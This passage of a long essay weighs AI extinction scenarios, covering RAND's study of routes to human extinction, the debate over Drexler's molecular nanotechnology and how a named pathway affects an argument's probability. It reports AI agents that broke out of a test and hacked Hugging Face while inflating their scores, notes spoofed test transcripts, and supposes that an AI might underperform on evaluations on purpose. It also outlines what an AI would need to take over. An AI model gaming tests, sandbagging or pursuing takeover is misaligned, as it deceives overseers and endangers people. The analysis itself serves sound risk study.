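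Outsiders have seen only part of the Hugging Face evidence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself found the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in. The public therefore depends on the company for most of what it knows about how the problem began. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe, which will reassure only readers who trust OpenAI to judge its own safeguards.

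Some sceptics distrust AI companies' alarming claims as much as their reassuring ones. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Los Angeles Times that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the companies recruit. A speaker who relies on test results needs to say who ran the test, because listeners may discount a developer's own figures.

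### RAND's search for a route to extinction

None of these tests came close to showing that an AI could kill everyone. In 2025 three RAND researchers tried to find out whether an AI could do so by known means. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers' hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so a single convincing scenario would refute it.

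The researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change because people commonly regard these as threats to human existence. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology only when describing the "most extreme cases" of concern about AI, in which people are nearly certain that a superintelligence would use something like it to wipe us out. Like Karnofsky, the researchers asked whether an AI could succeed, without considering whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

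The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's conclusions on each route, and Vermeer explains the main obstacles.

| Route | Conclusion | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | All of the world's 12,000 or so warheads would still leave survivors |
| Engineered pandemics | Not possible to rule out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
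| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear | Secretly producing a few hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases |

The last survivors would be the hardest to kill. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, the disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. An AI would therefore have to hunt down isolated groups after most of society had stopped functioning. Combining several disasters would make this easier, and the researchers thought a capable attacker might well do so.

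They also concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of these:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Yudkowsky uses the last requirement to argue for nanotechnology. RAND's researchers identified the same requirement without assuming any new technology, which suggests that scenarios based on known weapons have a real gap there.

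Vermeer said that human extinction would be very hard for AI to cause but was "not absurd". He opposed halting AI development and recommended fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Governments have reasons to adopt all of these even if no AI ever turns hostile.

### The distance from harm to extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected that RAND had asked the wrong question. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it argues that conquerors seldom kill everybody. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that killed 0.01% of a population might gain control of the rest, and could then kill them over any length of time.

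If that is right, the gap between today's tests and catastrophe is much smaller than RAND's arithmetic implies, because an AI would only have to defeat people, not find every one of them. The Dutch example offers only limited support, though, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could obviously do worse. The occupation also ended after five years, because other countries were still fighting Germany, whereas the Observatory needs the loss of control to be permanent and worldwide.

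One commenter thought that if a rogue AI would not be limited to RAND's three routes, the Observatory's reply should give a concrete example of another. The Observatory had suggested that an AI could manipulate the media or hack banks and hire people, but conceded that all of this was speculative and that calculations could hardly settle it. The Observatory was therefore objecting to a list of known dangers by arguing from an AI's general capability.

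Others have suggested that an AI could kill everyone in two stages, starting with known weapons. It might use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons to reduce humanity to a helpless remnant, then kill the survivors much later with whatever technology it had developed by then. This version does not require nanotechnology at the start, but the AI would still have to keep itself running between the stages.

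Extinction by AI is still a hypothetical concern, as Broad and Metz write in *AI could possibly end humanity*. They note that companies can still shut down systems that go wrong. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told them that we are "very far away", and that he worries far more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't refute him, since his comparison was about AIs that kill millions.

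A careful speaker could say that AIs have already broken out of a test and attacked a company, and that their hacking skills are improving quickly. She could add that she fears much worse from more capable systems. But if she presents the break-in as proof of the worse outcome, a listener who notices that it doesn't prove this may trust her less, much as leplen feared with nanotechnology.

### What the tests leave out

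Researchers tend to study dangers they can set up in a laboratory or on a server, and these may not be the worst ones. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a panel discussion held before the extinction study, Benjamin Boudreaux worried about harms that build up slowly, as climate change does, and weaken institutions. His colleague Jonathan Welburn's worst case was a collapse driven by extreme concentration of wealth and power. A ten-attempt trial can't measure either. Another panellist, Jeff Alstott, feared somebody would bring back smallpox, which is much closer to what laboratories now test.

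The extinction study has a similar mismatch. Its clearest route to extinction was deliberately heating the planet, and tests of an AI's skill at biology or hacking are weak evidence of whether it could secretly run a worldwide chemical industry. A speaker who cited only the best-tested dangers would leave out the danger that RAND's researchers thought might refute their hypothesis.

How well present tests predict later dangers depends partly on how suddenly new abilities arrive. One critic of the nanotechnology scenario expects molecular machines to develop gradually and spread through society, with earlier technologies giving people time to prepare defences. If so, researchers could add tests as each new danger becomes practical, and speakers would lose little by waiting for those tests before citing the danger. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to go from designing proteins to overwhelming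 power in a very short time, in which case the decisive test might come too late for anyone to cite it.

An AI can also interfere with a test. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to inflate their scores, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. A more capable AI that expected its developers to restrict dangerous models would have a reason to do badly on purpose, so a low score would be least reliable for the systems that worry people most.

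### False comfort

A listener who knows only about the tested dangers may think that a defence against each of them would make her safe. Shenk and colleagues' preparedness exercise shows that defences differ in how many threats they cover. Disease surveillance would be very valuable if an AI helped somebody release a virus, but almost useless if an AI hijacked a power grid. The proposals for more intelligence work and for tracking the spread of dangerous technology would help against a wider range of threats, including ones that nobody in the exercise had thought of.

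This objection applies to any list of dangers, and adding nanobots wouldn't answer it. A speaker can reduce the problem by telling listeners that the tested pathways are examples and that an AI might find others. Yudkowsky attached much the same warning to his nanotechnology scenario in 2008, and many readers still treated the scenario as the argument. Readers may make the same mistake about a simulated network attack, but they would at least be worried about something AISI has observed an AI do.

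## What is known about molecular nanotechnology, and what the dispute did to its proponents

No nanofactory exists, so nobody can test an AI on one the way AISI could test an AI on a simulated company. Researchers can still test the operation that nanofactories would depend on, by trying to put a few atoms in place mechanically and leave them there. A handful of teams have tried this since about 2008, and the most relevant results came out in 2025 and 2026.

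### A factory in a box

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory that would work more like a car plant than a bacterium. Drexler summarised the design in an exchange of letters for the magazine Chemical & Engineering News, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Conveyors would carry molecular parts to positioning devices. The smallest devices would bond molecules together, and larger ones would join the results into bigger parts, until the factory had made objects large enough to pick up. The factory would contain no living cells or roaming nanobots.

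Drexler described roaming machines in his earlier, popular book, *Engines of Creation*. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview for donors, he considers his analysis of those machines less certain than his analysis of the factories. Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria copy themselves while drifting through the air, so *Nanosystems* supports them less well than it supports a desktop factory.

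According to GiveWell, Drexler calculated that each device would carry out more than a million operations a second. He also calculated that a factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (a little less than three hours) and could double its own productive equipment in about the same time.

Such a factory would need about 5 × 10^15 devices to assemble a kilogram of carbon in 10,000 seconds, if each device placed a million atoms a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so one device working alone would take more than a trillion years. The proposals therefore rely on machines that make more machines.

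The devices would also have to be very stiff, because heat keeps everything at this scale shaking. If an arm behaves like a spring of stiffness s, heat moves its end away from the proper position by a typical distance of

√(k_B × T / s)

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre wavers by about 0.2 nanometres. That is more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, so the arm would often put its load in the wrong place. An arm a hundred times as stiff wavers by only 0.02 nanometres. An arm of a given shape also loses stiffness in proportion as it shrinks, which is why Drexler needed materials like diamond. With softer ones, parts would drift, each step would succeed only some of the time, and the machine would need other machines to repair it. A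 cell works roughly like that.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, thought Drexler's machines were physically impossible. His objections, first published in 2001, assumed that such a machine would grip atoms with fingers. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, there wouldn't be room for enough fingers to control a reaction (the "fat fingers" problem). An atom would also bond to the finger that held it and might not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem).

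Drexler replied that he had never proposed such a device. His machines would hold a whole reactive molecule and press it into position. The molecule's own bonds would keep its atoms together, so nothing would have to grip them individually. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without fingers.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that used them could not make anything that water would destroy. He added that living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If the machine worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

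Drexler answered that positioning the molecules would do much of what an enzyme does. A machine could hold two molecules in the best alignment while their natural vibration brought them together more than a trillion times a second. It could also keep them away from anything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose different molecules or a different target.

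Smalley was unconvinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but mostly not the desired one, and he expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger, since Smalley refuted a machine that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley also overstated the need for water. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006) mentions that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in watery surroundings. But Smalley had good reason to doubt the list of reactions, and Drexler had no experiment to answer him. None of the people GiveWell interviewed considered the exchange conclusive.

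Proponents have since proposed nine molecular tools for building diamond in a vacuum, in a 2008 theoretical study titled *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. The three main tools remove hydrogen, add hydrogen and place pairs of carbon atoms. The other six support them, for example as handles.

### Jones's critique

The physicist Richard Jones made a different criticism in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004). He thought Drexler's approach broke no physical law but was the least likely to succeed, because its supporters had underestimated how different the world is at the nanoscale. There, water behaves like a thick fluid, molecules constantly bombard a machine from all sides, and surfaces cling together, so a tiny submarine would be shaken about until it stuck to the first thing it touched.

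Drexler had argued that if evolution could make such good machines from soft materials by trial and error, engineers with diamond should do much better. Jones drew the opposite lesson, because evolution has had billions of years to adapt life to these conditions, and cells make use of the shaking and stickiness that would jam a gearbox. He recommended soft materials and designs borrowed from biology.

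Jones later conceded on his blog that Drexler's machines might work at 3 degrees above absolute zero in an extremely good vacuum. By the formula for thermal shaking, cooling them to that temperature from room temperature would reduce the shaking to a tenth. A factory could perhaps be kept that cold, but the diamondoid bacteria in *AGI Ruin* would have to copy themselves in warm air and survive in human blood.

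A reply to this kind of argument in *The hard limits of hard nanotech* points out that scanning microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades, which shows that heat doesn't rule out precise positioning. But a microscope's tip is part of an instrument the size of a bench, while every part of Drexler's arms would be small. Jones wrote on Soft Machines that somebody should simulate a moderately complex mechanism, such as a gearbox, at room temperature, which he thought would be easy.

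Editors have sometimes made Jones's position sound harsher than it is. In 2008, IEEE Spectrum gave an article by Jones a subtitle claiming that tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics". The Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology* contrasts that subtitle with the article itself. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it had an interest in pointing this out, but it was right that Jones had not made that claim in 2004.

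A chemistry blogger goes further than Jones and argues that no self-copying machine could outdo cells by working dry. He says that its parts would clump together without liquid, and that a vacuum inside it would leak whenever it took in material. He also says it couldn't remove carbon atoms from a diamond shell at low temperature, so it could hardly grow or divide. Commenters, who had no working example either, replied that he was changing one feature of a cell at a time, while a designer could change several at once, for instance by supplying power as electricity, which crosses a vacuum easily. One suggested using wet machinery to multiply and dry machinery to make the few products that cells can't.

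### The 2006 verdict

At the request of the US Congress, a National Academies committee studied the technical feasibility of molecular manufacture and reported in 2006. Although it identified no particular mistake in Drexler's calculations, the committee found them hard to evaluate because many of the central ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. It noted that showing by computer that a structure would be stable doesn't tell anyone how to build it. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of molecular factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

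The committee compared Drexler's work with the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, and with studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky's idea led to a satellite 54 years later, while no space elevator has been built, so the comparison doesn't show which way the committee leaned. To find out whether the theory was right, it recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to it. Supporters welcomed this as an endorsement of experiments, as in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

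### The laboratory record

The main attempt to build Drexler's machines in diamond was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, then make a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. When the computational physicist who had objected to the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" checked in 2023, the collaboration's list of publications seemed to contain only theory and simulation.

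One of its simulations tested whether a tool could leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small carbon cage that held the pair with two germanium or silicon atoms at its corners. When the tool was lowered, the pair bonded to the diamond and released about 3 electronvolts, over a hundred times the typical thermal energy of a molecule at room temperature. Lifting the tool away took about 5 electronvolts. A machine could supply that energy by pulling, but pulling does not determine which bonds break, and tearing the pair off the diamond took less energy than leaving it there. The placement failed four times in five with germanium and every time with silicon.

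The tools also interfered with one another. Two that met end to end would tend to fuse, and a tool could spoil itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour. A factory with trillions of tools would have to keep them apart.

A later simulation, which used a more detailed method, gave a much better result. Freitas, Merkle and others published it in 2006 as *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the work took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, and the germanium tool placed the pair successfully both at room temperature and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The physicist found it odd that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, but did not know enough about simulating mechanical force to call it wrong. A misplaced pair can leave a permanent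 defect in the growing diamond, so the patent document *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture* includes calculations of what happens when a tool misses its target.

Only one experimental group joined the collaboration. It was led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had criticised the proposals in 2004 and then agreed to test them. The group started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but obtained only a few blurred images of the surface. Moriarty said the trouble was mostly practical. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, the operator can restore it with a voltage pulse or a gentle push, but on diamond, which is harder, the operator has to take the tip to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare. The group switched to silicon, where it flipped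 a mechanical switch made from surface atoms, and never tested the carbon tool.

In 2023 Moriarty told the physicist that nobody had yet assembled even a simple three-dimensional structure with a microscope tip. Experimenters could slide atoms across a surface, as IBM researchers did in 1990 to spell the company's name, but reliably picking an atom up and putting it down was much harder.

A Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, which also works on silicon, has since come closer than anyone else in this record. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of the company's researchers, describes a tool molecule with a germanium atom at its centre and four arms. Three arms attach the molecule to a silicon surface, and the fourth points upwards and can present a single carbon atom with two hydrogens.

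The company then reversed the usual arrangement, in which the microscope's needle is the tool and the surface below is the workpiece. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes a set-up in which the tool molecules stand on the surface and the workpiece is the tip of the needle. An operator lines up a tool with a chosen hydrogen atom on the tip, brings the two together and removes the hydrogen. Chemists make the tools in advance as identical molecules, so the operator can presumably use a fresh one each time and avoid much of the tip repair that delayed Moriarty.

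In May 2026, Megan Cowie and colleagues at the company reported carrying out the step that the collaboration had only simulated. They placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on hydrogen-coated silicon, first singly and then in patterns. They also added one pair to another to build polyynes, chains of carbon atoms with alternating single and triple bonds. Future Timeline (2026) explains that each pair starts as part of the tool molecule, bonds to the silicon on contact, and separates from the tool as the tool withdraws.

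This is real mechanosynthesis with carbon, so the bleakest summaries from 2023 are out of date, and the claim that nobody can place carbon atoms mechanically is now wrong. However, the results come from preprints by the company developing the method, and other laboratories will need to repeat them. The company has not built diamond, a moving part or a tool that makes another tool. It has completed something like the first stage of the Nanofactory Collaboration's four-stage plan, but on an easier material.

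### Is it possible, and how soon?

People who argue about nanotechnology and AI often merge three questions: whether such machines could exist, how long humans would take to build them, and how long a superintelligence would take. Answering one does little to settle the others. The physicist thinks that humans are at least 60 years away from building them at the present rate. A defender of the AI scenario who debated the physicist at length agreed that humans won't manage it soon, but the two still disagreed completely about AI.

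| | Could it exist? | Humans alone | With very advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physicist, 2023 | 0–10% for a diamondoid factory that copies itself; over 95% for something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria | At least 60 years, if ever | A million superintelligences could not do it in a year |
| The defender, 2023 | 80% for diamondoid; 95% for any material | Not soon | About 50% within a few years, for a million superintelligences |
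| A nanotechnology strategy researcher, 2022 | 20–70% | 1–2% by 2040 | 40% by 2040, if AI transforms the economy before then and the technology is possible |
| Drexler and Chris Phoenix, 2015 | Yes | Perhaps a decade, given money and agreement on the method | No estimate |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes | No estimate in the scenario | About a week |

These are all guesses about slightly different machines. The strategy researcher called the 2040 estimates "very made up", and the defender admitted having no real basis for the 50%. Still, the answers in the first column are closer together than those in the last. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether the machines could exist is about diamond, and it shrinks when any material is allowed.

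The physicist and the defender disagreed mostly about what would slow an AI down, which the physicist expected to be experiments. Simulations rely on approximations, and good ones can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks. Then somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong, such as a colleague contaminating the samples. An AI that hired people for this would have to work at their speed, and one that wanted to do without them would first need an automated laboratory, which would itself take people and probably years to build.

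The defender thought that a million superintelligences would easily come up with the necessary insights, and that either experimental data or computing power would limit their progress. People would only carry out instructions, and an AI with the cooperation of an entire country might have an automated laboratory in a year or two. The defender preferred to spread the probability over many possible amounts of research, since nobody knows how much more the job needs than humans have done so far.

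A simple formula shows why the dispute matters. Suppose that a project takes humans 60 years, that a fraction e of that time goes on experiments that no one can hurry, and that an AI does the rest s times faster. The project then takes

60 × (e + (1 − e) / s) years

If experiments take up 30% of a 60-year project, even infinitely fast thinking leaves 18 years of work. At 5%, it leaves three years. To finish in a week, the AI would have to cut the time spent on unavoidable experiments to about 1/3,000 of the original project's length. Yudkowsky argues that a mind could run a million times faster than ours, but faster thinking doesn't shorten the experiments.

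An AI could reduce e by running experiments in parallel or by needing fewer of them. A better thinker might have saved Moriarty's ten months on diamond by choosing silicon at the start. But nobody in the collaboration seems to have worked out from theory that repairing the tip would be the main obstacle, and an AI without that information would also have had to find it out in a laboratory.

The defender also argued that the physicist's caution would have failed in the past, because someone in 1600 judging by the pace of invention would have put flying machines thousands of years away. The physicist replied that "at least 100 years" would have been right, and that for each invention that changed the world, many promising ones never worked. Both points are fair, but neither gives a value for e.

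They also agreed on a point that makes their dispute less important. The defender thought that a superintelligence was less likely to develop nanotechnology before taking over than afterward, while still on Earth. The physicist answered that nanotechnology developed after a takeover has no bearing on whether an AI could use it to defeat people.

### What protein folding shows

Supporters of the scenario were clearly right about one step, protein folding. AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem in 2020, though critics had once doubted that even a superintelligence could. One commenter, who doubts that Drexler's approach would work, agrees that protein folding turned out to be far easier than people had expected. It was a bad reason to dismiss the whole scenario, and the critics' mistake should make people cautious about calling other problems in chemistry hopeless.

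AlphaFold 2 is much weaker evidence of how soon an AI could build diamond machinery. DeepMind trained it on the structures of around 170,000 proteins, which laboratories had determined one by one over about half a century. It shows what an AI can do with plenty of experimental data, but almost none exists on mechanosynthesis. AlphaFold 2 also only had to predict the shapes of proteins, which fold by themselves, whereas an AI would have to build a nanofactory, which no one has ever done.

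The 2008 scenario also needs an AI to design proteins. Biochemists have made great progress in protein design too, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on it. But the designed proteins would have to serve as a crude factory that positions other molecules, and the strategy researcher noted in 2022 that nobody had demonstrated this.

Drexler himself favours starting with biological materials. According to GiveWell, he imagines a sort of 3D printer that works in liquid, is controlled by light, and moves its head in steps of about a nanometre. People would then use its products to make stiffer and more precise machines. Jones doubts that anyone could use the soft machines to build the stiff ones. He asked how a protein machine would help with the problem of tools sticking together, since a wobbly protein would hold a tool less steadily than a microscope does.

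### Would engineered biology do?

A superintelligence might not need the hard machines. Jones thought in 2004 that the quickest way to make useful nanoscale machines was to take living systems apart and reassemble them. Simple nanoscale machines already exist. One team has used a robot made of folded DNA against tumours in mice, and a British group has built a molecular arm, powered by changes in acidity, that picks up a cargo molecule and puts it down elsewhere.

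The commenter who was impressed by AlphaFold 2 thinks an AI would find synthetic biology more promising than diamond because it suits the physics. The main drawback is that biology offers no obvious way to make computer chips. Smalley made the same point about silicon, and it matters because an AI that kills the people who run its computers needs some way to replace the computers. The commenter could imagine an AI solving this problem with a mixture of living and solid parts, or simply using robotic factories. The factories would be easier to notice, but an AI could persuade investors to build them.

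The chemistry blogger is more sceptical, holding that evolution has already found most useful reactions that work at ordinary temperatures. A commenter replied by citing "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. No known organism is built like that, so evolution has evidently left some designs unexplored. The blogger answered that mirror bacteria would be no more capable than ordinary ones, though perhaps harder for immune systems to deal with. That difference may still be enough to concern someone worried about human survival, because a biological threat doesn't have to work better than an ordinary cell to be dangerous.

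The scientific case for soft nanotechnology is therefore much stronger than the case for the hard kind. Speakers can point to biology if they need only a self-copying machine that could do enormous harm, but if the machine must also make chips, they have to rely on machines that nobody has demonstrated.

### Missed dates

Proponents have repeatedly predicted molecular nanotechnology too early. In 1995 Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought progress had sped up since then, and guessed "no later than 2010". The Nanofactory Collaboration missed its 2023 target. The decade that Drexler and Phoenix mentioned to GiveWell in 2015 has also passed, but their estimate depended on substantial investment, which did not arrive.

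The missed forecasts are good evidence that the forecasters underestimated how hard molecular nanotechnology would be for humans to build, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, since none of the forecasts assumed one. Still, a chemist who learns that Yudkowsky was wrong by at least 16 years about when people would build the machines has a reason to put less trust in his estimate of how fast an AI would build them.

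### Grey goo and the struggle over a word

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that self-copying machines might escape control and consume the living world. This scenario became known as "grey goo" and reached a very wide audience. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a Wired essay by a leading computer scientist, named nanotechnology, robotics and genetic engineering as technologies that could make humans an endangered species. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was about a swarm of self-copying machines.

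By then there was also a large programme of ordinary nanotechnology research to protect. Smalley had campaigned for a decade for a national effort in the United States, and Baum reports that he thought talk of nanotechnology's dangers threatened public support. He ended his last letter to Drexler by describing a visit to schools near Houston and telling him, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had read 30 of the best student essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half of the writers assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried.

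Drexler thought the danger was a reason for the United States and its allies to do more research, and that falsely assuring people that his machines were impossible would cause a worse backlash later. He complained in the same exchange that this belief had delayed American work on them. *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), published by KurzweilAI, a site friendly to Drexler, likewise reported that US policy excluded molecular assembly.

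The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law on 3 December 2003, two days after the magazine's cover date. In it, Congress asked for a single study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, and did not use Drexler's name for his proposal. Congress took the frightening possibilities seriously enough to ask for a second study, on responsible development, that would consider self-copying machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. By 2015, according to GiveWell, the national programme had an annual budget of more than $1.5 billion but no focused effort towards Drexler's goal.

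In Britain, the Royal Society's 2004 report on nanotechnology was just as discouraging. GiveWell quotes the report as saying that the Society had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work. But the report gave the subject only two pages, which cited the exchange with Smalley, one paper that Drexler had co-written and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. GiveWell thought that these pages were about the mobile machines Drexler described in 1986, so their criticism may not apply to the factories he described in 1992.

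In the same year, Drexler and Phoenix announced that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines after all. They still held that runaway replicators were physically possible, but thought that ordinary weapons from nanofactories were a likelier and earlier problem. Drexler has since maintained that grey goo could not happen by accident, because somebody would have to design it. Newspaper readers could easily take these statements as an admission that the danger had been imaginary.

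This retreat hardly affects the AI scenario, in which the AI designs the replicators on purpose. Drexler gave up on grey goo as an accident, so anyone who cites him against Yudkowsky because "even Drexler gave up on grey goo" has misunderstood him.

Writers at the time pointed to both grey goo and rivalry as reasons for Drexler's exclusion. Nanobot's *Clash of the Nanotech Titans* (2003) attributes the quarrel partly to pride, reputation and a place in history. Funding also depended partly on the word "nanotechnology", which Drexler says he introduced in the 1980s for his own proposal. He later started calling the proposal "molecular manufacturing" because other researchers were using his word for other things. The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* describes the resulting "strange dual meaning".

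The mainstream benefited greatly from that double meaning. In 2004, The New Atlantis argued that politicians in Washington thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, while an industry figure, Modzelewski, dismissed it as fantasy and pursued much more modest aims. If so, Drexler's speculative story helped to raise the money, and he was then a liability to the people who spent it. The story had also drawn some of them into the field. Smalley, for example, told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology.

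Rivalry explains only part of the scepticism. Garfinkel (1990), a science journalist with a degree in chemistry, published technical objections in the Whole Earth Review a decade before the funding dispute. The magazine's editors introduced them with relief as the first public challenge to the science. Jones's criticisms were also about physics rather than money, and he told GiveWell that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. Drexler attributed the slow progress to a lack of agreement on whether the machines were feasible and how to build them.

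The available accounts can't separate these causes precisely, since fear of grey goo, competition for grants and honest technical doubt all counted against molecular nanotechnology between 2000 and 2004. But when leplen observed in 2013 that the subject didn't come up in seminars or win grants, that was partly the result of a political decision about what the national programme would cover. The National Academies' committee had asked for experiments, and for years afterwards hardly anyone had the money to do them. A materials scientist's unfamiliarity with Drexler's work is therefore poor evidence that it is wrong, though it is still a good predictor of how she will react when a speaker mentions it.

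## What a named pathway does to the strength of the argument

If a listener decides that molecular nanotechnology is impossible, how much less she should worry about AI depends on how the speaker used nanotechnology in the argument. If the AI could win only by building it, she can stop worrying. If it was one of several ways to win, she should worry a little less. If the speaker mentioned it only as an illustration, she should worry as much as before.

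### Required step, alternative route or illustration

Critics who call nanotechnology a burdensome detail are relying on the conjunction rule of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The claim that an AI will kill everyone with nanotechnology can't be more probable than the claim that an AI will kill everyone, because the second is true whenever the first is. But a speaker who says "an AI could kill everyone, perhaps with nanotechnology" has claimed only that an AI could kill everyone. The added detail can make her argument less probable only if the argument requires the AI to use nanotechnology.

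Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance somebody builds a hostile AI capable of attempting a takeover. Suppose also that nanotechnology would have a 20% chance of working for that AI, engineered disease 30%, and hijacked robots 30%.

If the AI needs nanotechnology, the total risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

If any one of the three routes is enough, and they are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.392. The probability that at least one works is 0.608, so the total risk is 0.5 × 0.608 = 0.304. That is about three times the risk from the first route alone (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), although no route has become more likely to work.

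Treating the three routes as independent is generous, because a single fact could defeat them all. Perhaps intelligence doesn't give an AI much physical power, because experiments are slow and humans start with the factories and the armies. Suppose this has a 40% chance of being true. To keep their overall chances at 20%, 30% and 30%, the routes must work with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2 in the other 60% of cases. If they are independent in those cases, they all fail with a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. The overall probability that at least one works is then 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.50, and the total risk is 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25.

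| Role of nanotechnology | Total risk | Total risk if nanotechnology is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Required step | 0.10 | 0 |
| One of three independent routes | 0.304 | 0.255 |
| One of three routes that all fail together 40% of the time | 0.25 | 0.225 |

The last column assumes that the listener's reason for rejecting nanotechnology doesn't affect the other routes. The assumption is reasonable if she rejects nanotechnology because diamond is hard to build with. But if she thinks that any AI would need decades of laboratory work to make a new weapon, she should also lower her estimate for engineered disease.

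The table omits pathways used only as illustrations, because in those cases the speaker's estimate comes from something else, such as the chess comparison. The lower-bound claim is closest to the second and third rows, since it treats nanotechnology as one of several routes, most of which nobody has named.

Each route is also a chain of steps. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the whole chain is more likely to succeed, but if alternative routes do, it is less likely that at least one works. Two required steps that each have a 50% chance will both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, and 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. For two alternative routes with the same chances, at least one works 75% of the time if they are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. A defender of the 2008 scenario can reasonably argue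 that an AI clever enough to design the first crude factory would probably manage the second one too. But that defender should also admit that an AI not clever enough for nanotechnology might fail at the other routes as well.

### The lottery tickets

leplen's lottery comparison in *For FAI* was a reply to the commenter who had imagined subatomic machinery made with a hard drive, and who hoped for one success among thousands of equally absurd ideas.

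If N independent ideas each have a probability p of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of a thousand independent ideas has a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 0.1%. That rises to about 10% if each idea's chance is one in ten thousand, and to 63% if it is one in a thousand. Nobody can say which of these values is right for technologies that no human has thought of.

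The commenter replied that leplen was confusing probability with difficulty. A random pattern of disk writes would almost never do anything remarkable, but an AI would search for a pattern that worked, and might or might not have enough computing power to find it. The lottery comparison is weak on this point, because someone buying tickets can't search for the winning number.

Searching helps only if there is something to find, and leplen was sure there was nothing to find on the hard drive. "I don't care how intelligent something is, physical law wins," leplen wrote, and pointed out that theory and experiment agree on one property of the electron to 12 or 13 digits. Someone else thought it "a tad hubristic" to conclude from precise measurements that physics had no surprises left, since some phenomena might appear only under conditions nobody has observed.

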